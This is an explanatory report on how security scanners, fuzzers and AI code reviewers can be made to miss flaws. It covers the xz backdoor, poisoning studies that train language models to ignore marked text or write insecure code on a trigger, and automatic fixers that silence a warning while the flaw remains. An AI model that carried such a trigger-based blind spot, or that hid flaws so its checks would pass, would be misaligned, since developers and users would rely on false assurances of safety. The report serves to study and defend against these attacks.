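Thornton's best defence, adding a static analyser's findings, needs only one call to the model. However, the test was unusually favourable to it because analysers could detect every flaw in the sample. When Liu and Gao gave models true notes from their own analyser about functions from real projects, accuracy rose by only about two points, which could be chance. Their other results suggest that an analyser's alerts are safer to pass on than its reassurances, since models tend to check the alerts. But when the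 reassurances were true, leaving them all out lowered detection by 10 points, so it is better to verify them before passing them on. Developers should not give the model an analyser's empty result as proof that the code is safe.

Sovrano and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, on 794 files with known flaws and found that the models tended to miss flaws near the end of long files. The usual remedy is to divide large files, and reviewing each file in pieces raised recall by an average of 37% relative to reviewing it whole. For one common web flaw, GPT-4o's recall went from about 31% to 41%. These models are now old, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

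Dividing a file also caused more false alarms, mostly because a piece often lacked the code that made its input safe. A reviewer that sees the caption enter the database, but not the function that cleans it, could reasonably report a flaw. Including the relevant definitions with each piece would help, but someone has to identify them. The best piece size also varied widely with the model and the kind of flaw.

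Finally, a gate should count a refusal or an incomplete review as not passed. Some of Cloudflare's models refused to answer or returned garbled text, and a system that blocks code only when it receives a clear warning would have let those scripts through. Liu and Gao likewise counted an answer without a verdict as wrong. One model they tested, Kimi K2.6, gave no verdict in 24 of 369 answers. At that rate, a strict gate would hold up about one change in 15 until someone reran the review or read the code. The gate also needs a record of which files the reviewer read, because a review can finish without covering all of them. When a team reruns a review, any earlier warning should stay open until someone resolves it, because a model may miss on the second run what it caught on the first.

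## Can a fuzzer or scanner be set up or altered to miss a flaw?

Someone who controls a fuzzer's settings can make it miss a flaw through the choice of which code it runs, which inputs it starts from and what it counts as a fault. A scanner can be made to miss a flaw in the same way by whoever sets its rules. In both cases, the tool still works exactly as designed. Anyone who can alter the tool's released software can make it miss the flaw for everyone who installs it. Comments and pull request descriptions don't affect a fuzzer, so a developer can't use them to stop it from reporting a crash.

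### How settings limit what a tool can find

Suppose the photo site uses an image library with 100 functions, and the fuzzer's harness reaches 80 of them. Billions of runs without a crash provide good evidence about those 80 functions but none about the other 20, because no input reached them.

Even for the 80, the evidence has limits. If each input has a probability x of causing a fault, then n independent inputs will all pass with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives, for large n,

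$$x \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After three billion runs without a fault, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than one input in a billion would cause one. This holds only for inputs like those the fuzzer generates. An attacker who has studied the code will choose an input deliberately, and it may be one the fuzzer would almost never produce.

Good starting inputs help a fuzzer reach code that random guessing would probably miss. Suppose a function runs only when the file contains a particular four-byte marker. A random guess is right about once in 4.3 billion tries, so a ten-minute run at 5,000 inputs a second, or three million tries, has a 0.07% chance of finding it. If one of the starting files already contains the marker, the fuzzer reaches the function at once. Many fuzzers do better than random guessing because they track which values the program compares, but they still benefit from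 good starting files.

Build options determine which code the tested program contains. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, uses a separate build script for each project. The script for xz Utils, a widely used set of compression tools, leaves out the compression code and the command-line programs, according to a copy kept by Android. This is reasonable, since attackers mostly supply files for a program to unpack. Other gaps look like oversights. OSS-Fuzz built libxml2, a library for reading XML files, without support for compressed files until *fuzz: Build with compression support on OSS-Fuzz* (Wellnhofer, 2024) added it.

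A fuzzer also needs a way to recognise a fault. A program that reads one byte too many often keeps running normally, so developers build it with a sanitizer, a detector that reports the mistake when it occurs. OSS-Fuzz supports three fuzzing engines in combination with sanitizers. Developers sometimes have good reason to turn a detector off. Fuchsia's *oss fuzz build*, a copy of a later libxml2 script, turns off leak detection for one family of processors because the detector crashed on them.

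Lasse Collin, xz's long-time maintainer, explains a similar exemption on the Tukaani website, in his review of the project's past changes. Some of xz's fast checksum code deliberately reads up to 15 bytes outside its buffer and ignores the extra bytes. This is harmless, but the sanitizer reports it as a fault, so Collin exempted the code. He calls the exemption "obviously scary" and planned to rewrite the code to make it unnecessary. His explanation is useful because another programmer can check it against a few lines of code.

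A static analyser's rules can also hide flaws. If someone wrongly lists a function as making captions safe, the analyser stops reporting any route to the database that passes through that function. Teams also need suppression lists, which make a scanner ignore particular alerts or files, to stop the same false alarms coming back every day. But an entry that covers a whole folder will also hide flaws that people add to it later.

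### When AI writes the harness

Writing harnesses is slow, and Google has used language models for it since 2023. Its post *AI-Powered Fuzzing* (2023) describes how software picks out poorly tested functions, then a model writes a harness and corrects it if it won't build. For one XML library, tinyxml2, this raised the share of lines that the fuzzers ran from 38% to 69%. In *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024), Google credited AI-written harnesses with finding 26 vulnerabilities, including one in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades.

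Google mainly measures whether a generated harness builds, whether it crashes, and how many lines it runs that human-written harnesses do not. These are sensible measures of effort saved, but not of whether the harness would catch a flaw. Google warns that running every line of a function doesn't prove it free of bugs, because the same lines can behave differently under different settings. A harness that always passes the same safe setting could run every line and never trigger the failure, and it would score just as well if a biased model had written it that way. A more direct test would be to plant known flaws in the code and check whether the harness finds them.

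Coverage reports can also leave out untested code. OpenSSF's *Fuzz introspector* (2026), a function-by-function coverage report for xz, lists only the functions in the fuzzers' programs, so it omits code that the build options exclude. If the image library's build excluded the 20 unreached functions, a report of this kind would show that the fuzzer had reached every function, even without any new testing.

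### The xz Utils case

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software developer, found a backdoor in xz that let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected Linux servers without logging in. Someone using the name Jia Tan had added it after doing useful work on the project for more than two years. During that time Lasse Collin, the project's maintainer, had made Jia Tan a co-maintainer.

Jia Tan had also made two changes to xz's settings in OSS-Fuzz. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates the first to 20 March 2023, when Jia Tan redirected OSS-Fuzz's bug reports to their own address. Collin approved this. On 7 July, Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to build xz without ifunc, a Linux feature that lets a program choose between versions of a function as it starts. Jia Tan's stated reason was that ifunc didn't work with the sanitizer that detects memory errors.

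*On the critical path to implant backdoors and the effectiveness of potential mitigation techniques* (2024) reports that a bot labelled the second request ready to merge because Jia Tan was a listed contact with a record of contributions. The bot did not check how the change would affect the test, and OSS-Fuzz accepted the request soon afterwards. Jonathan Metzman, a security engineer at Google, later explained that developers decide which parts of their projects OSS-Fuzz tests.

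The backdoor arrived seven months later and relied on ifunc. Evan Boehs's *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor* concludes that the July change appeared to be a deliberate attempt to mask the backdoor. Cox is more cautious and writes that the change "may well be innocuous on its own", although it helped prepare for using ifunc later. *On the critical path* accepts that there was a real compatibility problem.

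Bachmeyer (2024), in *Update on the distro-backdoor-scanner effort*, suspects that the July request had the cleverer purpose of keeping the backdoor out of any copy that OSS-Fuzz built, because turning off ifunc also stopped the script that installed the backdoor. Richard Jones (2024), who worked on the xz package for the Linux distribution Fedora, confirms that the script skipped installation when ifunc was off. Fedora's developers had turned off ifunc to get rid of a memory error, not knowing that the backdoor had caused it, and by luck this disabled the backdoor in the Fedora 40 beta.

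Even with ifunc on, OSS-Fuzz would probably not have found the backdoor. It builds xz from the Git repository, the project's public record of its source code. Collin, writing as Larhzu, notes in *xz backdoor* (2024) that the code needed to activate the backdoor was never in that repository. Jia Tan had put it only in the release archives, the packaged copies that Linux distributions download.

The installer also ran only with the GCC compiler and during the building of a Debian or RPM package, the two main formats for Linux software, according to Freund's original report, archived by Openwall (2024). For this reason, Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, told a reader that people who built xz for themselves might not be affected. OSS-Fuzz uses another compiler, clang, as a developer setting it up explained on a Xen Project (2024) mailing list.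 Readers of the original request also say Metzman believed OSS-Fuzz would have missed the backdoor.

The fuzzer may have processed part of the hidden code, which Jia Tan had disguised as test files, including a damaged xz file. Android's copy of the script collects xz's test files as starting inputs. If OSS-Fuzz was using the same script in February 2024, it passed the damaged file to the decompressor, which would have treated it like any other damaged file, and the hidden code never ran because the installer was missing.

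Fault detection did work on the packaged software. In early March 2024, Valgrind, a memory checker, began reporting errors at the backdoor's entry point in Red Hat's Linux distributions. Jia Tan quickly supplied a new version without the errors and gave a false explanation for them. This suggests that testing the packages users install would have been more likely to catch the backdoor than any change to the OSS-Fuzz settings.

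Jia Tan's motive for the July change remains uncertain, but another change to xz was clearly sabotage. The xz build compiles a small test program to check whether the system supports Landlock, a Linux feature that limits the damage a compromised program can do. Jia Tan added a stray dot to the test program so that it would never compile, and the build therefore treated Landlock as unavailable. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* describes the result as silently disabling Landlock. Jia Tan deliberately made a test give the wrong result, though the test checked for a protective feature rather than a flaw.

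### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Reading a scanner's source code won't necessarily reveal a bias either. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns readable source code into a program that a computer can run, and most compilers are built with an earlier copy of the same compiler.

Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions. When it compiles the system's login program, it inserts a backdoor. When it compiles a new copy of itself, it inserts both additions again. The compiler's author can then delete them from the source code, and anyone who reads that code will find nothing wrong. Anyone who rebuilds the compiler from the clean source will use the compromised copy, which will put both additions back.

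Thompson's compiler attack could target a scanner instead of the login program. The compiler would recognise the scanner's source code and leave out one rule when building it. Thompson pointed out that other programs that handle programs, such as assemblers and loaders, could carry the same kind of attack. Xz might be able to as well, since it unpacks so much source code. After the xz backdoor was discovered, Hank Leininger and others compared xz's output with that of other decompressors to check whether xz was altering code as it unpacked it. According to Leininger, as quoted by Bachmeyer, they found only minor bugs in the other decompressors.

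David A. Wheeler answers Thompson with a similar comparison, called diverse double-compiling. He published the method in 2005 and extended it in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Its simplest form requires the suspect compiler A, the source code s that A supposedly came from, and an independent compiler T.

1. Compile s with A, and confirm that the result is identical to A. This shows that the build is repeatable.
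2. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, B. It won't be identical to A, because T translates code in its own way, but it should behave as s specifies.
3. Compile s with B to get C.
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

In symbols, the last three steps are

$$B = T(s), \qquad C = B(s), \qquad C \stackrel{?}{=} A$$

If A has not been tampered with, A and B are both translations of s and should do the same thing with the same input. Compiling s with A gives A, so compiling s with B should also give A. If A contains Thompson's additions, they are not in s, so compiling s with T should not put them into B. C will therefore lack them and won't match A.

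The argument holds only if T compiles s correctly and does not contain the same hidden additions. T can be slow, or even compromised in some unrelated way. If the check is repeated with compilers from several unrelated makers, an attacker would have to compromise all of them. Compilation must also be repeatable, with no dates or random values in the output, and the computer that performs the check must be trustworthy. Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small compiler that had been deliberately corrupted. The method detected the corruption.

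A match proves only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to read the source. A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as a date stamp. A team could check a conventional scanner by checking the compiler this way, rebuilding the scanner with it and comparing the result with the released copy. The team couldn't check an AI reviewer's model this way because no source code fully specifies the model's behaviour.

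### Tampered releases

Attackers have altered releases of security tools, but in the confirmed cases they wanted credentials. The clearest recent example is Trivy, Aqua Security's scanner for known software vulnerabilities. Robert's *trivy act iv aqua security response* reports that an attacker stole a privileged access token in late February 2026. Aqua Security's *trivy supply chain attack* says the company replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, which left the attacker with access.

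On 19 March the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy. The attacker also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on the GitHub action, a packaged step that projects use to run Trivy automatically. A project using the same version label it had used safely for months could now receive malicious code.

The malicious version was available for about three hours, according to Fluid Attacks' *Use of software with malware In github.com/aquasecurity/trivy*, a copy of the official advisory. According to Aqua's timeline, its team contained the attack that evening, but VPNCentral's *Hackers hijacked Trivy GitHub Actions to steal CI/CD secrets* reports that the GitHub action stayed exposed until the next morning, about 12 hours. Three days later, two more malicious versions appeared on the download site Docker Hub, with no matching releases on GitHub, according to a message archived by Openwall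 (2026).

The added code searched the computer's memory and more than 50 file locations for credentials. An alert on the NHS Digital website advised organisations to treat any pipeline that had run the affected software as fully compromised and to replace all its secrets. Robert's timeline also includes a 24 March compromise of the GitHub action for KICS, another scanner.

Codecov, a company that reports how much of a program's code its tests run, had a similar compromise in 2021. Customers uploaded their results with a Codecov script, which an attacker altered to send customers' credentials to an outside server. The change went unnoticed for about two months, until a user saw that the script's checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, didn't match the published one. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* asks how many people ever make that comparison.

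As of October 2026, there is no confirmed public case of someone altering a scanner or fuzzer release to make it miss flaws. Accounts of the Trivy attack describe stolen credentials and do not mention altered scan results. They do show that the attacker could publish a new version of the scanner, and someone who can do that can also remove one of its rules.

It is hard to tell how reassuring this is. Theft may simply be more common, because stolen credentials are useful immediately, while a missing alert is useful only to someone who has a flaw to hide. But theft is also easier to notice, because it leaves traces that an omitted alert does not. The stolen data has to go somewhere, and someone may see the credentials in use.

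### Checking releases and settings

Digital signatures, the usual protection against altered releases, show only who approved a release. Jia Tan signed the malicious xz archives as a genuine maintainer. The Trivy attacker used one of the project's service accounts to start its release process, so any signature the process added automatically would have been valid.

Pinning would have protected many Trivy users. A project pins a tool by requesting it by a hash, a long code calculated from the tool's contents, instead of by a version label. An attacker can move a label to different code, but any change to the code changes its hash. Projects that had pinned the GitHub action to a good hash were therefore safe from the redirected labels. However, a pinned scanner gets no new rules or corrections until someone updates it, and a team that pins a bad version keeps using it.

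Reproducible builds let outsiders rebuild a release from its source code and check that they get an identical copy. Malka explains that the malicious installer in xz was only in the release archives, so a rebuild from an archive would have reproduced the backdoor, while a rebuild from the repository would have been clean. Comparing the archive with the repository directly would have been less reliable, because release archives normally contain generated files that the repository lacks. Jones doubts that even days of inspecting the archive would have revealed the problem.

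One remedy is to generate the archives automatically. Sourceware's *Security warning about xz library compromise* suggests that release managers compare their archives with automated snapshots of the repository, which would leave fewer unexplained differences. *On the critical path* also recommends a public log that links each release's hash to the exact source code it came from. With this form of provenance, a user could have rejected the two Docker Hub versions of Trivy that had no matching source release, and a project's owner could spot a release that nobody on the team had made.

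A genuine copy of a fuzzer can still have bad settings, so changes to its settings need review too. Someone other than the requester should approve any change to a harness, a detector, a build option or a suppression list. For xz, that reviewer would have been Collin, an unpaid volunteer with little time, who had already approved the change of contact. A project that small may need outside help, perhaps from the companies that depend on it.

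Reviewers can help by requiring each exception to be narrow and to have a stated reason and an expiry date. The later libxml2 script, for example, leaves out compression support only in builds for one sanitizer, so some fuzzing still covers that code. OSS-Fuzz might have been able to treat ifunc the same way, if the conflict really was limited to one sanitizer.

Whenever the settings change, reviewers should compare coverage with a list of functions from the full source code, not from the fuzzer's build. If the number of functions in the build falls from 100 to 80, the percentage covered may rise even though 20 functions are missing, and reviewers should find out why. The team also needs to protect the coverage tool. Whoever altered Codecov's script used it to steal credentials, but the same access might have let them overstate a project's coverage.

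## Can a model be trained to miss one kind of flaw?

Even an AI reviewer with sensible settings, installed from an untampered release, can miss a flaw because of what its model learned in training. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. Its developer then fine-tunes it, training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, and anyone with a copy of the model can fine-tune it again. People who influence the examples at any stage can influence what the model later reports.

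### How training can leave a blind spot

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to review code for sites like the photo site, using programs that its staff have labelled as flawed or safe. If the staff keep labelling programs with missing ownership checks as safe, the model will probably learn to pass them. Even if every label is correct, the model may not learn to look for missing ownership checks if none of the examples has one, unless it learned about such checks in pretraining.

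Average recall can hide such a gap, especially when the kind of flaw is rare. If four of the 200 flaws in a test are missing ownership checks, a scanner that overlooks all four loses only two percentage points of recall, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A trigger can narrow the gap further. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes poisoned models that behave normally until their input contains the trigger. A reviewer poisoned this way could report missing ownership checks in every test and miss them only in one company's code. The trigger can be a particular piece of text or something broader, such as which project the code belongs to.

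### The 250-document study

Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would be impractical for the largest models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) challenged that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute.

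The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 randomly scattered poisoned documents, meant to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

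In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. This held when the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and when fine-tuning taught a model to comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In the fine-tuning tests, a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. However, further pretraining on clean text gradually weakened the language switch.

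None of these experiments involved finding flaws in code. A model can produce gibberish without understanding anything, but a reviewer that misses one kind of flaw on cue has to suppress that warning and still give the others. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more documents. They also didn't check whether a behaviour learned in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The study is good evidence that a huge training set doesn't dilute poison as much as people had assumed, but it doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to bias a code reviewer.

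### Tests on models that review or write code

Research on poisoned code models began with small models trained for a single task, such as classifying or summarising code. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) summarises the early results. Code that never runs and unusual names could each act as a trigger, and poisoning 3–6% of the training examples could be enough. This work is now mainly of historical interest. The models Improta tested had a few hundred million parameters at most, and we can't infer much about a large model that can explain its verdict from a small classifier that has learned to associate an odd feature with a label.

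In the closest test on current models, *What the Model Cannot See* (2026), Mark Russinovich of Microsoft trained six open models, with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, to ignore any text enclosed in a particular marker. He then tried the method on code review, using 18 files that each had one real flaw inside the marked text. Qwen3-Coder, an 80-billion-parameter coding model, flagged all 18 before the training and eight afterwards.

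Even those eight warnings don't show that the model had read the flawed code. For comparison, Russinovich ran the original model with the marked text completely cut off from the rest of the computation, so that replacing it with other text of the same length changed nothing outside it. The model also flagged eight files in that test. A model that can't see the body of a function may report that the code is incomplete, or guess at a flaw from the function's name and inputs. The original model also raised warnings on about three of the 18 files when they contained safe code instead.

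The trained models would have looked normal to most buyers. On three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, five of the six models lost no more than 1.6 points on any test, and the sixth lost about 3.5 points on two of them. But a model that learned to ignore marked text in one kind of writing did not automatically ignore it in another. A 4-billion-parameter model that had learned to ignore marked text in news articles still flagged 13 of the 18 marked flaws, compared with 16 before training.

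To exploit such a model, an attacker needs access to its training and a way to put the marker in the code under review. Anyone submitting a pull request could insert the marker. The model also misses every kind of flaw inside the marker, not just one. Russinovich did not test whether a large model could learn to miss one kind of flaw wherever it occurs and still catch the rest.

Models that write code can learn something closer to this, which is to produce a flaw mainly when a trigger is present. For one class of flaw, a poisoned model in *Poison with Style* (2026) produced vulnerable code 90.9% of the time with the trigger and 5.8% without it.

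AISLE, which sells AI security tools, claims an even cleaner result for automatic fixes. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada reports fine-tuning five open models to add a harmless extra line whenever they fixed a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. According to Mada, all five models added the line in all 613 kernel fixes and in none of 328 other fixes, and every fix still removed the original flaw.

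No outside group appears to have checked these figures, and AISLE has a commercial reason to stress the danger. By the usual rule of thumb for zero observed events, finding no extra lines in 328 fixes is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.9%. The result is still plausible given the other studies. It suggests that a team could test a model on dozens of unrelated projects and learn nothing about how it behaves on the one that matters. It doesn't show that a model can be trained to overlook a flaw, because the models fixed every flaw correctly and the added line did no damage.

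### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

A model may also have a conditional bias that nobody intended. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is the best-known possible example. The security company tested DeepSeek-R1, a large open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks, each with 121 versions of the instructions. The versions differed in details about the customer that were irrelevant to the code, such as its industry or location. CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each version, for a total of 30,250 requests.

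With no added details, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the instructions said that the customer was in Tibet and that its product was an industrial control system, R1 did so 27.2% of the time. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it is closer to 43%. CrowdStrike also reports that R1's code was significantly less secure when the instructions mentioned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government has banned. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after planning the whole program.

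The 8-point gap is weaker evidence than it appears. Each version of the instructions received 250 responses, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 responses, and the responses are independent, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. With 120 versions, a few such gaps would be unsurprising. Chance alone wouldn't make them cluster around politically sensitive subjects, as CrowdStrike says they did. But its report doesn't include the rate for every version or the details of its statistical tests.

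The comparison also changes two things at once, so some of the increase could come from asking for an industrial control system, whether or not it is in Tibet. A better comparison would use the same request without the location, but CrowdStrike doesn't give that figure.

A language model judged whether each program was vulnerable. It was 91% accurate on 85 responses that a person also rated. Its mistakes could explain the gap only if it was harsher, or more often wrong, when the code or request mentioned a sensitive subject.

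CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's positions may have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which then affected its code. If the effect is real and this explanation is right, it would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training for one narrow purpose causes bad behaviour elsewhere. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause.

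This explanation has some indirect support. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined models whose training data included insecure code. They seemed well behaved in standard tests but gave more harmful or hostile answers when the instructions set up a coding task, and a later DeepSeek model, V3.1, followed the same pattern. This shows that a side effect of training can stay hidden until the context changes. However, in that study insecure code in the training data led to bad answers, while CrowdStrike's explanation requires political training to lead to insecure code.

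In the LessWrong post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz reports that several variations of the tasks and the judge failed to reproduce CrowdStrike's result. In one experiment, the judge rated 85% of R1's code as vulnerable even without sensitive words, so a relative rise as large as CrowdStrike's would have taken the rate above 100%. A reader who examined the responses thought the code really was that insecure, so the tasks may have differed from CrowdStrike's more than the judge did. gersonkroiz notes that CrowdStrike left out many details of its experiment and that the people attempting the replication had no background in security. The failure is a reason for caution about the original finding but doesn't refute it.

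Neither group tested R1 as a reviewer. A model that writes a weak login page for a customer in Tibet might still detect the same weakness in someone else's code. A more relevant test for AI reviewers would give R1 the same flawed programs with and without the sensitive words and compare how many flaws it reports.

### Screening the training data

A model's developer can look for poisoned examples before training or trace them afterwards. This requires the training data, which customers rarely have. One method, spectral signatures, also requires a model trained on that data. The model converts each example x into a list of numbers, R(x). Poisoned examples that share a trigger may all differ from the average in the same direction, so the method finds the direction v in which the examples vary most and gives each one the score

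$$\text{score}(x) = \big((R(x) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

where R̄ is the average of all the lists. Examples with high scores are suspect. A related method, activation clustering, sorts the examples into two groups by the model's internal activity and checks whether one group contains the poison.

Improta tested both methods, along with the static analyser Semgrep, on three small models trained to write Python. The poisoned examples contained insecure code but no trigger. Neither method could reliably separate them from the clean examples, because the poisoned ones had no unusual feature in common. Semgrep doesn't need a trigger, but it missed some poisoned examples and flagged some clean ones.

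A small error rate is a serious problem at the scale of pretraining. Suppose a training set has 200 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. A screen that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand would produce about 200,000 false alarms. Even if it caught every poisoned document, only about one flagged document in 800 would be poisoned. Discarding every flagged document would remove just 0.1% of the data, so automatic removal may be practical even though checking by hand is not. But a screen that missed half of 500 poisoned documents would leave 250 in the training set.

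### Searching a model for hidden behaviour

Someone who can only send requests to a model can still search it for some kinds of poisoning. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a tool that does this without needing the trigger. It works because a poisoned model that has written the first token of its insecure code tends to complete the rest, even when the trigger is absent.

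CodeScan adds many possible first tokens to a set of ordinary coding prompts. If the model keeps producing code with the same structure, CodeScan uses another language model to check whether that code contains the flaw in question. This second step is necessary because clean models also repeat some code, such as a list of the months, which looks much the same in every program.

Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models with three classes of flaw and report over 97% accuracy and an average F1 of about 0.98. CodeScan recovered the insecure code from 82 of 84 poisoned models. BAIT, an earlier tool that looks for repeated wording instead of repeated structure, recovered it from only 36, even when given the first token.

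The false-alarm rate is less certain because only 27 of the models were clean. Even if the scan raised no false alarms on those 27, the true rate could still be about 10%. As with any test on known flaws, the person running the scan must also choose which flaws to look for.

A bigger problem for buyers of AI reviewers is that CodeScan looks for insecure code that a model writes. A reviewer trained to overlook a flaw writes "no problems found", as a reviewer without that training often does, so CodeScan has no suspicious code to recover. It would need a substantial redesign to find that kind of bias.

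The search is much easier if a team already suspects a particular trigger. Russinovich put eight facts inside the marked text and asked about each. The original models answered all eight questions, while the trained models he describes answered none. He also used access to a model's internals to rank 192 possible markers by how strangely the model processed them, and the real one came first in every altered model. But he found that this method could not discover a marker that wasn't already on the list.

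### Comparing versions

Comparing a suspect model with another can reveal a change even if no one guesses the exact trigger. This is less conclusive than diverse double-compiling, because two models that haven't been tampered with will also differ in many ways.

The simplest comparison uses only the models' answers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers from DeepSeek-R1 and several other models to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. R1's answers consistently differed from the other models' answers, but answers from a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. Two services offering a model under the same name may therefore behave differently, so testing one isn't enough to clear the other. The other models were mostly Western, and the result might have changed with a different group. A difference in political answers also doesn't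 imply a difference in code.

A deeper comparison requires copies of both models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared models' internal features, which are patterns of activity that represent particular ideas. It identified a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and used 30 questions to measure the feature's effect on their answers. This suggests the method can find a bias nobody had specified in advance. But the paper doesn't provide an error rate for auditing code reviewers. A blind spot for one kind of flaw might also be a much weaker feature than a political position.

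### Inspecting a model's internal activity

A model can produce output denying that it saw something, even though its internal activity still records it. Russinovich tested for this with probes, small classifiers that predict what the marked text contained from a model's internal activity. Probes of ordinary models were right at least 99.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Probes of two simpler altered versions were still right 57% and 79% of the time.

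The strongest versions defeated this check, with probe accuracy between 2.2% and 4.5%, but they could still be detected another way. Russinovich measured how heavily each model drew on the marked text when processing later text, compared with an unmarked passage of the same length. The ratio was between 0.76 and 1.97 in the original models and at most 0.43 in the six altered ones.

That separated all six from the originals, but six models made by one researcher are too few to establish a reliable error rate. A simpler altered version of another model had a ratio of 1.01, well within the normal range, although a probe exposed it. Russinovich doesn't claim that altering a model to pass one check will always make the other detect it. Both checks also require a copy of the model and a good idea of which text it might be ignoring. Mada also recommends inspecting internal activity but gives no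 error rates.

A reviewer that has learned to treat one kind of flaw as harmless might pass the second check easily. It would read and use the whole program as normal, and only its judgement would be wrong. A probe could still be useful if the model's internal activity differed between programs with and without the flaw, even though the model reported both as safe. To build such a probe, an auditor would need examples of that flaw, so they would first have to suspect the right kind.

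## Can an automatic fix be accepted because the warning is gone?

A scanner that misses a flaw leaves the code unchanged, but an automatic fixer can change the code so that the warning disappears and the flaw remains. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) traces many bad fixes to using the same evidence twice. The fixer starts from one alert or crashing input, changes the code until that alert or crash goes away, and then treats its absence as proof that the fix is right.

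### How a bad fix survives each step

An automatic repair tool usually locates the flaw, proposes a change, rebuilds the program, runs the project's tests, and then rescans the code or replays the input that exposed the flaw. If a step fails, the tool normally tries again. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind in all seven finalists in that competition, which required programs to find and fix flaws without human help.

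Tools often locate a flaw from a crash report, but the program may crash far from the mistake. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler should pack a function call's arguments into an array when there are 15 or more, but in one case it used the wrong threshold and left them unpacked. The program crashed later, when another component tried to read the array. An AI agent added a check at that point, which stopped that crash. But the compiler kept making the same mistake, so similar calls could still crash, and some ordinary calls could silently use the wrong arguments.

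Automatic fixes often stop a crash by changing code in a different place from the developers' fix. In an older set of test flaws, developers had fixed 92 outside the functions listed in the crash report. In 64% of those cases, OpenAI's Codex changed one of the listed functions anyway and stopped the crash.

The proposed change may also hide the symptom everywhere. Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, gives the example of wrapping a Java program's entry point in code that catches every error. Rebuilding the program won't expose this, because a successful build shows only that the change is valid code. The fixer can also use the build to hide a flaw, by turning on a processor's memory protection and leaving the faulty code unchanged.

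A project's tests mostly check that its features work, so passing them may be weak evidence that a fix is secure. The tests can also miss damage that a fix does to those features. Zhang and colleagues describe a patch for an image library that removed a crash but produced the wrong colours along the edges of pictures, and the library's tests still passed.

A rescan has the same limits as the original scan. *SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) lists several repair tools that check a patch by rerunning a static analyser. The analyser drops its alert when the code no longer matches its query, either because the flaw is gone or because the new code takes a form the query doesn't cover. Rerunning CodeQL on a fix from Copilot Autofix should catch a change that does nothing, but it can't catch a remaining flaw that CodeQL's queries don't cover.

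### A fix that checks only one end

Suppose the photo site copies each caption into a 64-byte buffer and reads the caption's length from the uploaded file. The program stores the length as a signed integer, which can be negative. A fuzzer reports a crash with a length of 100, because the copy runs 36 bytes past the end of the buffer. The fixer adds a check before the copy:

```c
if (len > 64)
    return ERROR;
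memcpy(buffer, caption, len);
```

The program now refuses the reported input. But −1 is not greater than 64, so it passes the check. The copying function, `memcpy`, takes an unsigned size, which cannot be negative, and C converts −1 to the largest value that type can hold. On a 64-bit computer, the program therefore tries to copy

$$2^{64} - 1 = 18{,}446{,}744{,}073{,}709{,}551{,}615 \text{ bytes}$$

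The complete fix checks both ends of the range:

```c
if (len < 0 || len > 64)
    return ERROR;
memcpy(buffer, caption, len);
```

| Length | Original code | Incomplete fix | Complete fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Overflows | Overflows | Refuses |
| 0 | Copies | Copies | Copies |
| 64 | Copies | Copies | Copies |
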